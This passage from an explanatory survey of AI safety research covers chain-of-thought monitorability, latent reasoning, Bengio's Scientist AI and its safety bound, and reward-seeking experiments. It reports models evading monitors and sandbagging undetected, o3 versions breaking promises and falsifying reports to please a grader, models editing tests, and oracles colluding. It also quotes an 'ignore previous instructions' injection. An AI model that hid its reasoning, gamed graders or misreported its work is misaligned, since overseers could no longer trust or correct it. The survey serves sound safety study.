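A planted hint is also only one kind of influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, such as models arguing for the same answer to two opposite questions. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely. Another test, in *Position* (2026), changes the factor that was decisive according to the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a dam controller's stated reason for releasing water was a forecast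 of rain, a dry forecast should lead it to hold the water.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe another failure, in which the model needs to write out its reasoning but the words don't reflect the underlying computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing steps and checking whether performance drops as expected. A model might also hide information in its choice of words. Researchers test for that by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning and checking whether performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

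### Training on outcomes

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This gives the model no direct reason to explain itself accurately, since a misleading explanation gets the same reward as an honest one. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise suspicious thoughts in the written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

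OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. The worst results came from tests that instructed it to evade monitors, and OpenAI saw no sign that it hid messages in ordinary text.

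Other developers report less change. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier version, while Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

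Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their own output. Monitorability improved in all three models they tried this on, each of which had become harder to monitor. Readers could then predict more of what the models would do, which is useful for catching harm. However, a reader can predict an answer well from reasoning that leaves out some of what influenced it.

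### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model may not need to write down its reasoning. At each step, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, which it normally turns into a word that it then reads back in. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes latent reasoning, in which the model feeds the vector itself back in and produces words only for the final answer.

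A vector can carry far more information than a word. A model choosing from 100,000 possible words conveys at most about 17 bits per word, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 4 reliable bits each could hold 16,384 bits, nearly a thousand times as much. These figures are upper limits, and a model may use little of the extra capacity. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the same comparison in general form and describes putting thoughts into words as lossy compression. Davies and Bearman think dropping words could bring significant gains in efficiency and capability, which gives developers a commercial reason to try. As of their November 2026 paper, no leading model was confirmed to use a fully latent design.

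Astra may have taken a step in that direction. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that it uses "recurrent depth", which means running information through the same layers several times before producing a word. If so, the model would still write out its reasoning but depend less on the written steps. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design, and its chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable.

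Astra can do a lot without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test on 37 sets of tasks in which the model had to answer immediately. The paper estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, immediate answers improved from 28% to 92% correct. The time estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the sets, so the researchers added imaginary longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Its abilities are also uneven. It solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles, and the median estimate was about 2 to 3 minutes across the sets that gave a usable estimate of their own.

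The researchers also added meaningless text to the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after a competition mathematics problem raised Astra's score by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the model apparently used the added tokens for extra computation. Written reasoning may sometimes help for the same reason, regardless of its content.

This trend can arise in ordinary designs too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction during early training to better reasoning without written steps, and draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) reports further evidence for the same link. Developers improve text prediction to make models more capable generally, so ordinary progress would make written reasoning less necessary.

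Having AI agents reason in readable words is still worthwhile for now. In one of the same 37 tests, Astra monitored other AI agents for sabotage. With false alarms held to 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and 54% when it saw only their actions.

### What carries over to cognitive emulation

All these experiments used ordinary language models rather than a CoEm system, so they can't show how well a system would work if its builders had chosen what each component knows, or whether it would pass Conjecture's swap test. CoEm was never meant to rely on a model's account of itself, so a low faithfulness score for Claude or DeepSeek doesn't measure how well CoEm would work.

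A CoEm's scaffold could make the answer depend on the written steps by passing only the written result from one step to the next. In work that Young reviews, researchers had models translate questions into computer programs and then ran the programs, so the readable code produced the answers. This works only for questions that someone can express as code. Other researchers found that splitting a question into subquestions made the reasoning more faithful. But Bu and colleagues measured the largest losses in the strict arrangement, where the scaffold passes on only written results, so a CoEm's builders would have to write much better hand-offs or accept some of that loss.

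Requiring hand-offs between steps to be in words doesn't reveal the reasoning within each step. A step that takes a person twenty minutes may look small enough to check, but on some tasks Astra can do that much work without writing anything. A CoEm built on such a model would need much smaller steps, and therefore more hand-offs. The alternative is to use weaker models that can't do as much unwritten work.

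## Scientist AI: training a predictor that does not act

Cognitive emulation would make AI safer by making its reasoning readable. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal depends less on people following each step. Developers would train a predictor to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. This training should give the predictor no incentive to mislead its users, even if they can't fully understand how it works.

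*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described Scientist AI without equations. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit institute in Montreal, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) then defined its parts mathematically and gave conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

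### The 2025 design

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals before people could lose control of it. They thought that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. By a goal they meant a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else differs. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns from records which tumours are malignant has none, but it would acquire one if its developers counted every malignant case twice. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and affect the world only by giving probabilities.

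The 2025 design had two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an "inference machine" would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each theory's weight in the average is its posterior probability, which is proportional to

(prior probability of the theory) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

The prior favours short theories. In the usual version, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. A theory that takes 10 more bits to state than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and the two become equally probable only if the data are 1,024 times more likely under the longer theory.

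Averaging the predictions of different theories guards against overconfidence. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that a drug will damage the liver while the other predicts that it won't. The average is a 50% chance of damage. Ordinary training doesn't push a network towards that answer, because a network that learns only the second theory fits the data just as well, and it would predict almost no risk.

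Bengio and colleagues suggested using generative flow networks (GFlowNets) to find theories. These networks learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, a well-trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system trained only to maximise the score would keep producing the theory that scored 6. Researchers had so far used these methods on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models, and nobody had shown that the methods would scale.

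### What changed in 2026

The 2026 design has a single Predictor, written Q, in place of the separate world model and inference machine. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Theories are now statements with probabilities of their own. Developers would train the Predictor towards the posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here D is a fixed set of training records, and P is the result of updating a broad prior on D by Bayes' rule. The Predictor is a world model in the sense used earlier, because it can estimate what would follow from an action.

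Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of its network, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because the data are poor.

The 2025 plan included short-term work that would build on existing language models, but the 2026 Predictor would not start from one, because those models have already trained on text that mixes what people claim with what is true. Its developers would have to label the text before training the Predictor on it.

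### Recording who said what

Contextualization means rewriting training text to distinguish "source S said X" from "X is true". Each record must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, where, and when. Most text would become communication acts, because the process uses that label unless there is a good reason to use the other.

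One of Bengio and colleagues' examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, which explains gravity on its website by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. In contextualized form, this becomes a record that the society made the claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, so the Predictor can learn from it without learning false physics. The same method works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", which becomes a record that someone said hello.

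An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its writer would, so it learns to complete a flat-earth page with more flat-earth claims. It may pick up people's goals the same way. If a character in a novel begs not to die, the model learns to write that plea. Contextualized data presents the plea as something a character said, and the Predictor's task is to explain it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to keep the Predictor from adopting the drives it reads about, but they have not tested it.

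They also expect some protection against hostile text. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", an ordinary AI agent may obey them, whereas the Predictor would receive only a record that the page contained those words. An attacker might still corrupt the labelling process.

### Three reports about a drug

An example with invented numbers shows what the labels are for. Suppose that 20% of drugs of a certain kind work, and a medical website reports that a new one works. The site publishes such reports about 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, so the report is four times as likely if the drug works. This raises the odds that the drug works from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

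Two more websites then publish the same claim. These sites repeat 90% of the original site's reports without checking them, and they would have been just as likely to repeat this one if the drug were useless. Their pages are therefore no further evidence about the drug, and the probability stays at 50%. If both sites had tested the drug separately and were as reliable as the original, the odds would have risen to 16 to 1 and the probability to 94%.

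Next, a trial measures patients' recovery and finds no benefit. Suppose trials of this size find no benefit for 10% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. The odds that the drug works fall by a factor of eight, and the probability drops to 11%.

| Evidence so far | Another copying site will say the drug works | The drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 90% | 50% |
| Original report and two copies | 90% | 50% |
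| Original report, two copies and failed trial | 90% | 11% |

Both columns of percentages are correct. A model trained only to continue text learns to predict what the next site will say, but does not separately predict whether the site is right. Given the three web pages and asked whether the drug works, its most likely continuation is "yes". With contextualized data, "a fourth site says the drug works" and "the drug works" are different statements, and a user can ask the Predictor about either.

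No record in the example shows whether the drug works, so the Predictor has to estimate this as a hidden variable, something that helps explain the data but is never directly revealed by them. Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the possible explanations include "X is true". Training then adjusts the Predictor's estimate of X along with its other estimates, although nobody supplies the right answer.

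The Predictor might learn to treat a statement such as "the drug works" as meaning "respectable sources say the drug works", rather than as a claim about the drug itself. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the Predictor would seldom see a plain statement that somebody had checked. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact is usually the simplest explanation for many records. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that one fact helps to explain trial data, doctors' advice and patients' complaints of dizziness, in every language. A theory built only from what people say would have to explain each of these separately.

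This reply is strongest where measurements can contradict opinion, as the trial's results did. On questions nobody has measured, the truth and the consensus may predict the same records. Bengio and colleagues treat the reply as an assumption that developers would need to test.

### The Explainer

In practice, nobody would tell the Predictor that two of the websites had copied their reports. The 2026 design therefore adds an Explainer, a trained component that proposes intermediate statements worth considering. In the drug example, it might propose "two of the sites copied the original". The Predictor assigns a probability to that statement, and the system uses that probability to work out the answer.

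Suppose that copying and separate testing seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting all three reports is about 26% if the sites copied and 11% if they tested the drug separately, so the reports themselves raise the probability of copying to 70%. The drug has a 50% chance of working if they copied and 94% if they didn't. Before the trial, the combined estimate is

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.94 ≈ 0.63

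If all three pages contained the same odd spelling mistake, copying would become much more likely and the estimate would fall back towards 50%.

There are too many possible statements to average over all of them, so the Explainer is meant to find a few that matter. The system can draw several sets and average the results. The Predictor can also answer immediately, without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to human intuition, and the longer route to deliberate reasoning. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which could justify more confidence than the network's first guess.

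The intermediate statements resemble the written reasoning of today's language models, which often leaves out what influenced the answer. But Scientist AI calculates its answer from the probabilities of those statements. A user who doubts the 63% can see the 70% for copying and ask about it separately. Training would also penalise probabilities that contradict one another. However, a neural network still produces the 70%, so the judgement behind each step is as opaque as it was in Conjecture's programs.

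Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to avoid unjustified confidence. At one setting of their definition, it fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the true posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, which is the difficult part. The posterior is usually impossible to calculate exactly, and nobody has measured how close the Predictor would get to it with a feasible amount of training.

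### Leaving the actions to the scaffold

The Predictor can't search a database or run an experiment, so the scaffold does these things when the system needs them. The scaffold also chooses the questions and decides whether to release each answer. It can use the Predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer when the predicted harm is too high. Documents from a search must go through contextualization before they reach the Predictor.

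Bengio and colleagues want any goals of the whole system to be written in the scaffold's code, where people can read and audit them. An engineer who wanted the system to plan releases from the dam would have to specify how bad a flood would be, as in a system with a separate planner.

A little code around the Predictor is enough to turn it into an agent, as with the dam's world model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that preventing people from building dangerous agents this way would require guardrails, security and law. The 2026 formal guarantees cover goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of it.

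### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards or selects a model for the effects its outputs have on the world. Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training objective, to each adjustment of the weights, and to the choice of which saved version to keep. It forbids developers to:

- reward the Predictor because its answers led to a good outcome, or penalise it because they led to a bad one
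- do the same on the basis of outcomes that they only predict or hope for
- choose between saved versions by what happened after people used them, including how accurate their forecasts turned out to be
- feed the results of the Predictor's own answers back into the training run that produced it
- train a component to choose searches or other tools for their effects on the world, when it should choose them only to improve predictions.

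The rule even forbids rewarding the Predictor for preventing disasters. A Predictor trained to prevent floods might skew its estimates to influence the dam engineer's decision, as the oracle did earlier.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the consequences of publishing its own answers. Developers may include the observed consequences as ordinary records in a later, larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. The scaffold may also take consequences into account, provided it follows explicit rules that people have audited.

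The ban on choosing versions by their later accuracy is needed because some forecasts make themselves come true. Suppose a pharmacy chain publishes forecasts of whether a drug will run out. If the forecast is below 50%, customers ignore it, and the chance of a shortage is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they hoard the drug, and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be correct once published. But the average squared error would be 0.09 for forecasts of 10% and about 0.01 for forecasts of 99%, so a developer who kept the more accurate version would be keeping the one that caused shortages.

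Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a shortage for each forecast the chain might publish. The scaffold would find that 10% and 99% are both consistent, and could follow a written rule to publish the less harmful one.

They also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance, based on symmetry. Some future outcomes are interchangeable, meaning nothing in the past gives a reason to treat them differently. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if swapping such outcomes throughout its questions leaves its answers unchanged.

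One example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for "right" becomes the actual chance of moving right. A Predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting 75% for "right" whenever the marker was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 75% for "right" at +3 must forecast 75% for "left" at −3. The forecast at −3 would push the marker away from +5, so the Predictor can't steer it there from every starting point.

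The symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0, because that goal treats left and right alike. The definition protects only against goals that some symmetry of the world would change, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how many dangerous goals that covers. A partly trained Predictor will make lopsided mistakes, so they require symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces. They describe even this as a strong requirement that is difficult to test from outside.

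### Evidence that rewards produce unplanned goals

Bengio and colleagues blame unintended goals on two stages of ordinary training. Learning to imitate human text may also teach a model human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards, then favours outputs for their effects, including their effects on the grader. A model that learns to work out what the grader wants will score well on nearly every task, even if its developers wanted something else.

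This is difficult to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained both further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

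The researchers needed documents about both parties because, in early trials where they described only one, models apparently assumed that any party they hadn't described wanted the same thing. They also checked the method on models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

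Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, the models' preferences changed much less across versions. This suggests that the training specifically strengthened the grader's influence, rather than just making the models more responsive to the documents.

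In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
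|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from doing so, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late version could therefore look very honest on a test, but this behavior might disappear once it expected a different grader or none at all. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

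Models that had learned to cheat during training were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for code that passed automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

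Højmark and colleagues cite related behaviour in another developer's model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

The main result comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, a rise from 16 points to 78 is large and supports Bengio's claim that rewarding results can strengthen a tendency that developers did not ask for. The study did not include a model trained only to predict, so it can't show whether Scientist AI would avoid the problem.

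### What LawZero has specified and built

Contextualization is the largest gap in the design. Bengio and colleagues state what the process must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. Such an algorithm would have to identify who is speaking throughout an enormous body of text and decide which records count as facts. A nurse's note that a patient's temperature was 39°C, for example, is partly a measurement and partly a person's report of one. Labelling it as a claim is cautious, but if nearly every record becomes a claim, the Predictor has few facts to check the claims against.

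The opposite mistake, labelling a claim as a fact, is worse. In the drug example, suppose the process labelled the original website's report as a factual observation that the drug works. Bayes' rule treats an observation as certain, so the estimate would rise from 50% to 100%. The failed trial could not lower it, and the Predictor would have to attribute the trial's result to chance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that labelling errors will happen, and suggest checking data quality and making answers more cautious where the records look doubtful.

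Other parts of the proposal are also still requirements. The training objective must reach its minimum only at the posterior, but the 2026 paper doesn't settle on a particular objective. The paper suggests that developers could write one that is consequence-invariant by definition. It also argues that contextualization adds information to text without removing any, so a good enough Predictor could in principle predict the next word as well as a language model does. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not test this claim.

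LawZero has since been working on the components. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components of the Scientist AI at scale". The announcement did not name the components or give any results. That November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said Bengio's researchers were still building the honest AI. Its expected first use may be narrower than the full design. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented it as a way to monitor and block AI models already in use.

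Developers could test parts of the idea before building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an ordinary language model further on contextualized data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. They also propose questions that differ only in form. A tester could ask for the probability that a drug works and the probability that a website says so, then reword both questions and translate them into another language. The two questions should get different answers, but rewording or translating a question should not change its answer. If the estimate that the drug works rose each time another site copied the report, the Predictor would still be failing to separate what people say from what is true.

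## Can a pure predictor stay free of goals?

A Predictor could pass every test of rewording and translation and still be dangerous if training had accidentally given it goals. Nobody can yet look inside a large network and rule this out, so Bengio and colleagues tried to put a mathematical limit on the chance, arguing that very few of the networks training could produce would be dangerous.

### The safety bound

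The designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the AI escaping human oversight. They then compare a future in which the scaffold releases the Predictor's answers, except those its guardrail blocks as too risky, with one in which it releases nothing. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers raises the odds of H by more than a limit the designers have set. If they allow at most a doubling, a Predictor whose answers raise the chance of H from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, because the odds rise about tenfold.

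The next step is to group Predictors by their training loss, which here measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Training starts from random weights. Among random networks with a given loss, some share is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share at any level of loss. Training may favour the dangerous networks over others with the same loss, and C_bad is the most by which it can multiply their share. The theorem is

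chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

and it holds at every step of training. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The table shows why, with invented figures for three levels of loss.

| Loss | Dangerous share of random networks | Largest share after training | Chance that training is at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
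| Low | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 90% |
| Medium | 0.5 in a billion | 0.5 in a million | 9% |
| High | 0.1 in a billion | 0.1 in a million | 1% |

Weighting the third column by the fourth gives about 0.95 in a million. The theorem uses the worst row for every level, which gives one in a million.

The bound's usefulness depends on C_bad. If C_bad is a million, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. If it is a billion, the bound is 100%, which no probability can exceed anyway. Bengio and colleagues formally require only that C_bad be finite. This is a weak requirement, since no training could multiply a share of one in a billion by more than a billion.

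C_bad measures how much more often training picks dangerous networks than a random draw would, among networks that predict equally well. It could be small even though training changes networks so much. For example, training reliably finds networks that can translate French, while almost no random network can, but the networks that can also have lower loss, and C_bad compares only networks with equal loss.

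Nobody can make that random draw in practice, because picking weights at random would almost never produce a network that predicts as well as a leading language model. So nobody can count how many such networks are dangerous. In an online discussion of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, one commenter said that people probably don't consider this procedure, picking random weights until the loss is low, safer than ordinary training.

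### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument that R_shell is small depends on the harm requiring many wrong answers that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would require the Predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

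This figure is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network the same weights produce all 10,000 judgements, so one flaw could cause every error. If one Predictor in a million had learned that flattery never hurts anyone, and this made it approve all the replies, at least one Predictor in a million would be dangerous, however many replies the harm required.

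A more detailed version of the bound makes room for this problem. At a given level of loss, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − d·Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors with that loss can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly the dangerous ones become rarer as d grows. N is the number of patterns of error that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for random networks that are biased towards danger from the start, and K allows for the possibility that the training signals happen to favour dangerous networks.

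With d at one million, Ψ at 0.001 and the first three terms totalling 55, the bound is e^−945, which is practically zero. If Ψ were 0.00005 instead, the exponent would be +5 and the bound would exceed 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Ψ can become very small if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks can vary widely with little change in loss. A single flaw that affects only the safety questions could be such a case.

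### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem itself is simple algebra. Most of the safety case rests on the premises in the lower rows of this table.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given C_bad |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small for serious harms | Argued |
| C_bad is small because training never rewards consequences | Argued |
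| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would be safe to use behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The last assumption is not obviously true, because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the odds of H by up to 1%. If the effects compound, a thousand answers could raise the odds about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system would have to show how the limit on each answer controls the total risk, for example by giving the system a fixed risk budget.

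With unlimited computing power, the last two assumptions would be enough by themselves, because the Predictor would match the posterior and the posterior would be safe. The bound is for real training, which stops before the Predictor matches the posterior and might pass through dangerous Predictors on the way. LawZero said in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The result for unlimited computing power supports this, but C_bad × R_shell is the same whether or not the Predictor is accurate.

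The premises are easier to refute than to confirm. Researchers could train many networks from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim that R_shell is tiny. But if they tested 1,000 random networks from one group and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the group are dangerous, which is a much weaker bound than one in a billion.

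Bengio had described the result more confidently in an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said it would protect people against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. That description is fair only if C_bad is small. He also said that adding noise to training would help secure the guarantee, but the July paper leaves the effect of noise on C_bad for future study.

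The guarantee also requires developers to train from scratch, starting with a random network. Dangerous models could be much more common among networks that have already learned from ordinary human text. LawZero hopes to fine-tune existing models as a cheaper demonstration. Bengio thought this would probably be fine, but accepted that the guarantee would no longer apply. He had also told Fortune (2026) that a technical solution seemed increasingly achievable within a reasonable number of years, though he said this optimism is uncommon among researchers who focus on catastrophic AI risk.

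### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser is a goal-directed process that nobody specified but that training produces inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues analysed the dangers of such processes in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Predicting people well may require something like planning. To predict a grandmaster's next move, for instance, a network may have to search for good moves. This is harmless as long as the search only helps to predict the grandmaster, but a similar process could come to steer the network's answers towards a goal of its own. If that process also had a model of its own training, it might predict accurately while errors would cause training to change it, and mislead people later.

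A commenter on the 2025 paper worried that a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might work out how to be deceptive itself.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound doesn't depend on where the errors come from. An inner optimiser would have to get many harmful answers past the guardrail to cause serious harm, which would take the same rare pattern of errors as an accident, and training would never reward the optimiser for succeeding.

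This reply moves the problem into R_shell and C_bad but doesn't remove it. Ten thousand matching errors are very unlikely as separate accidents, but one process with one goal could produce them all. These errors might also hardly change the loss. If training gave equal weight to a trillion questions, errors on 10,000 would affect only one hundred-millionth of the total. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which would help, although nobody knows the right answer to many of these questions.

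A defender of the 2025 proposal made a more modest argument in the same online discussion. Training a system for years on a company's share price would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, because such training selects directly for changing the world. Today's reinforcement learning also selects for this, but over shorter periods, and training that scores only the answers themselves selects for it least. The defender accepted that an agent could still appear by accident, but saw no reason to think this was equally likely under every kind of training. The grader's growing influence on OpenAI's o3 fits this view, though that study had no pure predictor for comparison.

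Another commenter noted that the safer kind of training loses some of its benefit if it needs more computing power to reach the same ability and if more computing power makes agents more likely. The commenter suspected that the net effect depends on which ability the system has to reach, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

### Theories that contain strategists

The bound treats the posterior as the standard of honesty, so it doesn't help if the posterior is misleading. Paul Christiano has argued that a prior favouring short theories could produce a misleading posterior. Some very short theories describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using such a prior to make important decisions, and arrange for part of their universe to match that person's data.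 A theory that takes its predictions from that part of their universe would be correct until a decision mattered to the beings, and would then predict whatever suited them.

For example, suppose this theory takes 10 fewer bits to state than the true one and has fitted the data equally well so far. It is then 1,024 times as probable. If the true theory gives a planned action a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the beings' theory gives it 0.1%, the posterior probability of a disaster is about 0.12%. An honest Predictor would report that figure, and the guardrail would probably let the action through. Nobody knows whether a theory of this kind would be shorter than the true one.

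Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If a theory that includes such an agent became dominant, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior that gives weight to such a theory will also predict the harm the agent does, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

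The point about caution holds for a criminal or a rogue AI in our own world, because a theory that includes one predicts its crimes, but it doesn't hold for Christiano's beings, because a theory that includes them predicts whatever they want people to believe. Asking for explanations is more promising. In the example, the Predictor would assign 99.9% probability to the statement that such beings control the data, but a person or the Explainer would have to think of that statement first.

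Bengio and colleagues also require theories to use the same causal laws for the future as for the past. This excludes a theory in which the beings change the laws on a certain date, but not one in which their rule has always been to tell the truth until the stakes are high.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A Predictor with no goals and a sound posterior can still change the world, because people act on its answers. For example, if it forecasts whether a bank will fail, a low probability of failure reassures depositors, and a high one makes them rush to withdraw their money.

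| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 10% or less | 5% |
| More than 10% | 98% |

As with the pharmacy's forecasts, either of two answers, 5% or 98%, would be correct once published. If developers rewarded the oracle for accuracy, it would score best by giving the harmful one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this was a huge flaw in earlier ideas for training oracles, because a system that has the goal of predicting well in future has a reason to make the world simpler, even by getting people killed.

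Stuart Armstrong, an early writer on Oracle AI, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the developers score the oracle only when this happens. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, so its best answer is the bank's chance of failing if nobody reads the answer, which is 15%. It can still cause a bank run, though it has no incentive to. If the bank's regulator published the 15% estimate, depositors would panic and the bank would almost certainly fail.

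The 2025 version of Scientist AI similarly proposed asking for predictions about an imaginary world where the AI did not exist or had no effect. One commenter objected that this essentially fails if systems collude. For instance, even if people don't read one oracle's answer, they might read another's, and each oracle could write answers that help the other's forecasts come true. The 2026 guarantee covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave groups of interacting Predictors to future work.

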